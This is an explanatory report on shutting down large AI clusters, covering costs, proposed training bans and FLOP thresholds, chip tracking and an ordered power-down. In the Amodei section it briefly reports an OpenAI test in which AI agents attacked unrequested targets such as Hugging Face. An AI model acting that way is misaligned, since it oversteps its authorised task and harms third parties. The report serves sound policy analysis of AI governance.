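# Shutting down large AI computing clusters: technical steps, support for workers and regions, and economic costs

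## What a cluster is and why some people want to shut clusters down

An AI cluster is a set of specialized chips networked to work on one job, usually in one data center or a group of neighboring buildings. Companies use clusters to train AI models and run them for customers. The largest clusters use about as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Because the most capable models need enormous numbers of chips, some politicians, researchers and campaigners hope to slow or stop AI development by targeting clusters. Their proposals range from banning new data centers to replacing chips already installed. No government has published a full plan for a shutdown.

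### The parts of a cluster

The basic unit of a cluster is the rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall. The chip designer Nvidia sells one that holds 72 of its Blackwell chips. Such a rack uses more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. Cables and switches connect the chips within each rack and the racks to one another, so thousands of chips can exchange results while they compute.

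Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries the heat to equipment outside the building. Some sites evaporate water in cooling towers, while others use air-cooled chillers, which work like refrigerators and lose much less water. Either way, the outdoor units are large enough to see in satellite images, which makes a large cluster hard to hide.

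Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or from both. Diesel generators provide backup during outages. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of them. These generators can't replace the main supply, because under US air pollution rules a site with gigawatt-scale generators could reach the threshold for a major permit after running them for a few hours. Based on overhead factors from Epoch AI, the AI chips use about 41 percent of a site's power at full load, other computing equipment uses about 30 percent, and the rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

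Clusters do two kinds of work. The first, training, sets or changes a model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that make up the model. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same job for weeks or months, and the operator saves copies along the way, called checkpoints, so the run can resume after a fault. Researchers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs on floating-point numbers, or FLOP. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

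Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request uses a small share of a cluster for a short time, and distance hardly matters because a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. An operator can therefore move inference to another site much more easily than a large training run. Many sites can do both training and inference, as Epoch AI notes in its database of AI data centers, so a rule against training does not directly determine which buildings to close.

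### Who owns, rents and pays for clusters

A single cluster can involve half a dozen companies. At Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings and Nvidia supplied the chips. Oracle owns those chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand there and that Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

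Hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, own many of their data centers outright, and Google and Amazon also equip them with chips they design themselves. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies that rent out AI chips and have often borrowed to buy them. Some arrangements mix ownership and leasing. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally of technology companies' capital spending, Meta owns 20 percent of two projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished facilities from 2028 and 2029.

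The money for clusters used to come largely from the hyperscalers' own earnings. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that companies are now relying more on debt, and that four of the five biggest spenders spent more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Suppliers also depend on this planned spending. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. A shutdown would therefore affect lenders, landlords and chipmakers as well as the company that trains the model.

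### A hypothetical 1-gigawatt campus

The example used here is a hypothetical campus with 1 gigawatt of IT power, meaning the power capacity of the computing equipment alone, scaled up from Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 824 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 1,019,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip used as the unit for comparing clusters. One of its eight buildings holds about 50,000 chips on 103 megawatts. At the same ratios, 1 gigawatt supports about 485,000 chips with a capacity of 1.24 million H100-equivalents. At its theoretical peak, such a campus could repeat the computation behind Grok 4 in under two and a half days, though real training runs achieve only part of the peak.

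Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a cluster at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Clusters with newer chips may cost more. Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer of AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

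| Feature of the campus | Value |
|---|---|
| IT power | 1 GW |
| Peak facility power, including cooling and losses | about 1.4 GW |
| AI chips (Nvidia Blackwell) | about 485,000 |
| Racks of 72 chips | about 6,700 |
| Computing capacity | 1.24 million H100-equivalents |
| Capital cost | $38 billion |
| Yearly cost of owning and running it | about $8.5 billion |

The last line comes from a separate model by Epoch AI of a typical hyperscaler campus. It converts the purchase price into a yearly charge with a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that an owner must earn back each year to repay it with interest over the asset's life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, so the $26 billion and $12 billion above become charges of about $6.2 billion and $1.6 billion a year. Electricity, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 71 percent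 utilization, adds only about $0.6 billion. Foxconn's figure for a Vera Rubin site is $1.3 billion, which is still much less than the capital charge. Switching the campus off would save its owner the power bill and some upkeep, but most of the yearly cost would remain.

The yearly cost depends more on how long the chips last than on the price of power. It rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

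### The size of the industry in 2026

*The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimated that year's spending on clusters at about $670 billion for the largest US technology companies, or about 2 percent of US GDP, and at almost $1 trillion worldwide. In October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast combined spending of $720–740 billion, up from the little over $640 billion they forecast in January, by Fitzgerald's count. Adding SpaceX, which now includes xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion, or roughly 2.5 percent of US GDP based on the Carnegie paper's figures.

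These company totals overstate spending on AI clusters in the United States. They include sites abroad, and Amazon's total also includes much besides data centers. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter. *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's overview of its research, gives a narrower measure, putting investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

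Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, probably about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (with a range from 30 to 79 percent). The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts. The hypothetical campus would rank third by power, behind Colossus 2 and an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic. It would hold about 6 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It would not rank third for long, because the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. For the same reason, any rule that singles out clusters by a fixed size will cover many more of them within a few years.

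### Four meanings of stopping

Public debate runs together four measures that would treat the campus very differently.

| Measure | New sites | Training at existing sites | Inference at existing sites | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on new data centers | Building stops | Continues | Continues | Stays in use |
| Halt to large training runs | May open for permitted work | Stops above a set scale | May continue | Stays in use |
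| Temporary shutdown | Depends on the order | Stops | Stops | Stays on site, fit to restart |
| Permanent decommissioning | Depends on the order | Ends | Ends | Leaves the site |

If the campus is already running, a construction moratorium costs its owner nothing and may raise the rent it can charge, because new competitors cannot open. A halt to training leaves only inference, so the financial effect depends on whether there is enough paying demand for inference to fill the chips. A temporary shutdown cuts off all revenue while the capital charge continues. With decommissioning, the owner writes off whatever remains of the $38 billion, less the resale value of the parts.

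The word *moratorium* adds to the confusion, because campaigners use it both for a stop to building and for a stop to AI development.

### Who asks for what

Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026, according to MacCarthy and Klaus's *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on data center construction. Higher power bills and unwelcome building projects drove much of this opposition. The paper cites one estimate that 41 percent of planned US capacity is in states that back a pause, but neither the ballot measures nor a pause would shut down clusters already in operation.

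Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 to restrict AI development itself. According to the official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who evade the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty." In the terms above, this is a halt, and inference on existing models could apparently continue. Sanders asked in an interview whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control." Cappelletti (2026) writes in an Associated Press report,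 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for none of the four measures, though people often count him as a supporter of a stop. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, first with outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, then through common limits among companies in democracies, and finally through agreements with authoritarian governments. His two reasons are that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that in a test at OpenAI a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack,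 including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He argues that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei disclosed a training delay in a second essay on November 30.

In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an even more cautious letter. They asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not call for anyone to slow down immediately (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026).

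David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calls for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on AI development. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he argues that a ban on new data centers is not enough, because existing chips can still be used to train models. He proposes a "hardwired pause," which would replace today's general-purpose chips with ones that can only run approved models. His plan comes closest to decommissioning, though it would retire the chips and keep much of the service they provide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty for an international halt.

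### The case against stopping

Opponents of a shutdown most often cite competition with China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They add that such governments tend to hide failures, so a race they lead carries a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. If so, a halt confined to democracies could increase the danger it aims to reduce. How soon that would happen depends on the size of the lead. The United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has just 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Those figures suggest that the U.S. lead could survive a pause of some months, but they are much weaker evidence that it could survive an indefinite one. That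 is why Krueger insists that the indefinite pause he proposes be international, and why Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek agreements abroad.

The same logic applies between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may become necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics of the July letter suspected established companies of seeking rules that suit themselves, and pointed out that the signatories' employers could in theory simply stop.

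A halt would also give up benefits. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, people would die of illnesses that AI might have helped to treat had it not been halted. Supporters of a halt have to weigh those deaths against a risk that nobody can measure well.

In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay in opening a 100-megawatt US data center costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. At ten times the size, the 1-gigawatt campus would lose $5.5 billion. Stopping a site that already runs would probably cost more, because installed chips lose value while they stand idle, and the model is of a late opening, when many of the chips have yet to arrive. Losses could also spread, because a few technology companies make up an outsized share of the US stock market.

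A market fall in November erased about $3 trillion, and Trump blamed the Democrats' election victories. MacCarthy and Klaus think overinvestment is the more likely cause, because AI stocks had dropped before the vote, after the research firm Gartner forecast $7 trillion of infrastructure spending through 2030 against $3.6 trillion in related revenue. By their account, some of the losses people would blame on a halt were coming anyway. They also doubt that the AI race is worthwhile, since they consider existing models good enough for almost all normal business uses. They expect scarcer data centers to push developers from training toward inference even without a ban.

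### What the proposals leave out

The proposals discuss verification at length but contain little about workers, regions or compensation. Amodei puts embedded evaluators first because they would let outsiders check whether a company keeps its commitments. Krueger reports an analysis in which governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips, and says that his plan would not wreck the US economy. The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill covers monitoring, criminal penalties and diplomacy, but includes no provision for employees, host communities or owners. About 3,000 people were working on the Abilene site in July 2025, when Crusoe was still building it. The summary includes no claim that they or the surrounding county could make under a federal pause, and it does not specify who, if anyone, would pay for Oracle's idle chips.

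## Choosing which clusters stop, and in what order

A government that plans to stop AI development first has to decide the scope of its plan. It could close every large cluster, close only those used for training, or keep them all open and ban training runs above a set size.

Closing every large cluster is the simplest rule to enforce, because inspectors only have to confirm that each site is off. It would also stop people from running existing models there, which matters if any of those models are dangerous. But it would end every service the chips provide, so Barnett (2026) treats a general power-off as a last resort in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

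Closing only training clusters would spare many of those services, but the category is hard to define. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the share is probably under half even with the AI labs at Google and Meta included. An order to close those companies' clusters would leave most of the world's AI chips running, and a developer could rent some of them to keep training.

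A ban on large training runs avoids this problem because it applies wherever the run takes place. It also has to cover far fewer sites than a ban on inference would. Barnett notes that training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while only a few chips can run it. Existing services continue, which makes the ban cheaper and probably easier to pass, but inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the chips that stay on.

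The ban also leaves a gap if existing models can do AI research themselves. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines how far this is already happening at one company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the past year's speed-up in research there. He argues that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in the computing used for experiments, and that this favors restricting that computing. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45. If a government cut research computing by 90 percent and labor stayed the same, progress would continue at about 35 percent of its former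 rate.

Inspectors could monitor the companies as well as their clusters. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that US and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to code, messages and records of computing use. The inspectors could then restrict research by autonomous AI systems and check that operators had refitted certain data centers for inference only. This would close some of the gap, but each country would have to open its leading companies to its main rival.

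### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposal for a training ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban. The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and on-site inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing. These runs may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

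A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model, for every model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to prevent large improvements to them. The coalition's technical body may grant exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including runs above the main limit.

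To enforce these limits, the draft has governments track the chips. It covers any cluster with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which together have 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or are in machines connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits per second. Each of the hypothetical campus's 6,700 racks has about 184 H100-equivalents, so each would exceed the threshold on its own.

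Each country then has 120 days to find its covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments update it at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before chips move and wait for the technical body's approval.

The draft would halt training, but most large clusters could stay on. Large data centers would stay where they are and keep their private owners, provided that inspectors can monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to secure sites, where their owners could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Operators would have to power off chips only if inspectors can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing.

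The timetable is less settled than the limits. In notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest a staged variant, in which countries declare and centralize sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. They acknowledge that stages would give states more opportunity to hide chips. An appendix gives another schedule, in which monitoring covers clusters above 10,000 on day 1, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. It allows two years for the rest, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline for everything above 16 H100-equivalents. The schedules are consistent only if 120 days is the deadline for owners to report and two years is the time authorities need to find those who did not.

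### How quickly a cluster reaches each limit

The 16-chip line follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. If a training run uses half of that 8-bit capacity, the chip is back to about 989 trillion. Sixteen chips together perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the times are:

- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
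- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore pass the monitoring limit in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. Under the same assumptions, the campus, with 1.24 million H100-equivalents, performs about 1.23 × 10²¹ operations a second.

| Total computation | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | The 1-gigawatt campus |
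|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes | 82 seconds |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours | 14 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | 117 days | 28 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2,000 years | 32 years | 117 days | 9.4 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, because no developer could start a run and divide it among a million chips so efficiently. Even so, periodic visits would be useless at a site of this size. The staged variant allows the largest sites 10 days, which would be long enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's. The ban on training would therefore have to take effect immediately, even if registration took longer.

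### Why the limits differ by a factor of 1,000

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify limits. The four are the institute's draft, the "Compute Pause Button" described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). Two of them also cap a cluster's speed, in operations per second.

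| Proposal | Training ban above | License or monitoring above | Cluster speed ban above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ per second |

The main difference between the bans is whether they would cap future growth or push training back below the scale companies already use. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP might stop very little at first, because it leaves room for a run twice the size of Grok 4's. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

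The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why its draft sets the limit so much lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, so the institute prefers to stop well short of today's best models, even though it doesn't think they are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. It also expects any agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, by which time better methods would get more out of the same computation. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars. Two openly available models were trained with more computation than the limit allows, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

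Two of the plans are stricter than their training limits suggest, because they also cap computing speed. At 16-bit precision, the campus's speed is about 12 times Aguirre's cap and about 120 times Miotti and colleagues' cap. If the caps apply to the whole site, its owner would have to close it or split it into separate clusters. Under the institute's plan, the training limit is much lower, but the owner could keep the site whole for inference. In *A Narrow Path*, the speed cap also restricts training more than the training limit does, because a cluster running at the cap would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

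Existing laws use similar compute thresholds for milder purposes. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The institute would ban training runs a tenth of that size. The 2025 US AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶ FLOP to define "controlled models." *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

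### Finding the clusters

A strict limit is also harder to enforce, because a smaller cluster is enough to break it. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷. Under the institute's limits, governments would therefore have to find clusters that they could almost ignore under the looser plans.

Governments would do much of the search by requiring owners to report their clusters and comparing the reports with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI analysis that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, the analysis attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted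 for. A sales record may also identify an owner without showing where the chips are.

For large sites, authorities can check the records against overhead images. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has a large footprint and power supply, and Scher and colleagues think governments could locate such sites within days or weeks. A site with 10,000 uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but its cooling equipment is unusual for a building that small. One image classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. That test was too small to establish the size at which detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better.

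A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Smaller clusters are also harder to identify from electricity records. A 10-megawatt load stands out to a utility, but it could also be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and a 100-kilowatt load resembles those of millions of commercial customers. To find small clusters, authorities would have to depend on sales records, building permits, interviews, whistleblowers and undercover operations against illegal sellers.

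These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide clusters. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Krueger cites a more optimistic analysis in which governments could control more than 99.9 percent of chips, but even then as many as 20,000 H100-equivalents might remain outside their control. If gathered in one place, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

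Barnett also warns that states may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centers, and that a state that expects a ban may stockpile chips before it begins. He therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now and encourage small buyers to rent computing from cloud companies instead of owning the hardware. He thinks control would be difficult to regain once chips have spread widely.

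New chips are much easier to track because so few factories make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, Broadcom alone would add about 2.6 million during the 120-day registration period, enough for two of the hypothetical campuses. A register of existing clusters would therefore be out of date before it was finished unless tracking at the factories began on the same day as registration.

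### Too loose or too strict?

A fixed limit on training computation permits more capable models over time, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The institute's draft uses an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about sixfold, and Barnett cites a range that extends to sixtyfold. Training Grok 4, released in mid-2025, took 500 times as much computation as the draft allows. A training run at the limit could match Grok 4 in early 2031 at the threefold rate, around the end of 2028 at sixfold, and in early 2027 at sixtyfold.

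The 16-chip threshold would also have to fall. If each chip's productivity tripled every year, five chips could do about as much after one year as 16 do now, and after three years one chip could do more. Authorities are unlikely to be able to monitor every computer that powerful, and Scher and colleagues consider it undesirable to try.

They would slow this process by banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or reduces the computation it needs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, which makes a ban conceivable, though AI systems that can do the research would undermine it. The head of the technical body could also lower the limits immediately if a delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel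 revise the limit when a model reaches a given test score with less computation than its predecessors.

Another option is to limit a result of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Better methods could not loosen such a limit in the same way, because it would apply however little computation a model used to reach it. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers could use that stage to make their models more capable while staying within a loss limit.

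None of these remedies keeps a fixed FLOP limit safe for long. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and the arithmetic supports this view.

Others might object that a 16-chip threshold is needlessly strict. Sixteen H100s would take about 1,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training. Even if training became ten times more efficient, 64 chips would take about 25 years to produce a comparable model, and models of that scale have so far caused no catastrophe. On this view, a government has no good reason to monitor a university laboratory with 17 chips.

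The objection is strong if the aim is to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models. But the institute wants to keep new models well below that level, and 64 chips could reach its 10²⁴ limit in six months. The disagreement is therefore about the training limit. If negotiators raised it to 10²⁵ FLOP, they could raise the line to 160 chips and keep the same two-year margin.

The difficulty of enforcing a low threshold is a better argument for raising it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute itself concedes that 16-chip clusters probably can't be monitored reliably, so the rule would mostly affect owners who report honestly. It also wouldn't stop people from using existing models, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits within the memory that the draft allows an unmonitored cluster.

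### A worked order of closure

If a government chooses the widest scope and closes every large cluster, the largest sites are generally the most urgent, because they can break a limit fastest and are the easiest to find. But size is a poor guide to which site should shut down first, since a large site may also run services that people can't safely lose. The draft's exceptions for medicine, driving and safety tests apply to training, so a full shutdown would need its own list of protected services.

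Operators would first move ordinary computing that shares a site with AI chips, such as hospital records, emergency call systems and payments. These services need little or no AI capacity, but they would fail if an operator cut power to the whole site. Operators would next move AI services whose sudden loss could injure people or expose important systems to attack, such as tools that clinicians rely on and software that detects intrusions into power and water networks. Business software would follow if capacity allowed, and consumer chatbots could stop without being moved.

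If essential AI services take up 5 percent of the hypothetical campus, they would need 62,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere, about half of one building at Abilene. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than capacity, so finding that many chips could be difficult while training continues. Stopping training first would free chips at the sites chosen to receive these services. The government would need to know how many chips each site uses for training. Few companies publish such figures, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how that company divides its computing. The services would also need chips that can run their software, which may rule out some sites that use chips designed by Google or Amazon.

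The following schedule combines the draft's staged variant with its 120-day deadline and adds the transfer of services.

| Time | Clusters | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Known sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents | Officials record locations, list essential services and choose receiving sites |
| Hour 0 | All | Training above the limit stops, and no chips may leave their sites |
| Days 1–10 | Above 100,000 | Inspectors register the chips, and essential services begin to move |
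| Days 11–40 | Above 10,000 | Registration continues, and the largest sites close as their essential services start working elsewhere |
| Days 41–120 | 16 to 10,000 | Owners report the rest, and small clusters move to declared sites |
| After day 120 | Receiving sites and undeclared clusters | Receiving sites close last or stay open under monitoring, and the search for hidden clusters continues |

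Under this schedule the campus would stop training immediately, transfer its essential services over the following weeks and shut down completely by about day 40. Operators should test each service at its new site before closing the old one. If a test failed, the building hosting that service could stay on while the others closed.

An international closure would also have to balance the burden between countries. Because most of the world's high-performance AI computing is in the United States, a first stage aimed at the largest sites would probably fall mostly on American companies. If only the United States paused, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The American and Chinese governments could shut the same percentage of their registered capacity at each stage, so that neither side had closed much more than the other, even briefly.

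Governments would probably agree last on what to do with military and intelligence clusters. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but it still requires proof that their chips aren't doing forbidden work. If a government refused to provide that proof, its rival would have to decide whether to close its own remaining large sites without knowing what the other side's sensitive sites were doing.

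## Stopping the work, powering down and confirming that a cluster is off

When a government orders a site to close, the operator has to switch things off in the right order. Running jobs need servers, servers need storage and cooling, and all of these need power, so the operator stops the jobs first and cuts the power last. If the hypothetical 1-gigawatt campus has about 40 days to close, moving customers will take most of that time. Switching off the equipment should take a day or two.

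### An orderly shutdown

| Step | What has to happen first | Likely fault | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze new jobs | Staff list every program that can start work | An automatic tool restarts a job | Chip use rises after the freeze |
| 2. Save or discard checkpoints | Officials decide whether owners may keep them | A saved copy is incomplete | The copy fails to load in a test |
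| 3. Move customers | Receiving sites have the chips, software and data | Some other service relies on this one | Errors appear elsewhere during a trial cutoff |
| 4. Disconnect the outside network | Staff have a separate network for controlling the building | The cutoff blocks that network too | Temperature and power readings stop arriving |
| 5. Stop the servers | Jobs have ended and the grid operator knows the timetable | A server hangs and stays on | The rack's meter still shows a load |
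| 6. Stop the storage | No server is still writing data | Recent data never reaches the disks | A file check finds errors |
| 7. Stop the cooling | Servers and storage are off and have cooled | A pump stops early or a pipe leaks | Temperature rises or pressure falls |
| 8. Isolate the backup power | Fire and security systems have another supply | Generators start on their own | Voltage returns to a dead circuit |

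Staff carry out the freeze in the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. They normally let running jobs finish, but under a halt they have to end large training runs at once. Chips fail so often in a large run that operators set up software to restart the run automatically. Unless staff turn that software off first, a run may restart a few minutes after they stop it.

Saving a checkpoint is quick. The checkpoint holds the model's weights and the running averages that the training program needs to continue, which together take up about 14 bytes per parameter with a common training method. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the checkpoint would be about 14 terabytes, and storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second could save it in about 140 seconds.

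It is harder to decide whether the owner may keep a checkpoint of the training run. A checkpoint protects months of spending if the halt is temporary, but anyone who gets a copy could resume the run on other chips. Officials could let the owner save one copy and then hold it under seal. They would need to settle this before the order takes effect, because staff can't recover a discarded checkpoint.

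Customers take the longest to move, partly because they have so much data to transfer. Sending 100 petabytes over a connection of 1 terabit per second takes more than nine days even if nothing goes wrong. Customers also overlook some dependencies, such as a payment system that calls a model at the site to screen for fraud. Before the final cutoff, operators can find these dependencies by blocking traffic for an hour and watching for errors.

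After that, staff shut down the campus's 6,700 racks in groups. At 100 megawatts of computing equipment an hour, the job takes ten hours. Staff have little reason to go faster, since the sudden loss of such a large load can disturb the grid's frequency.

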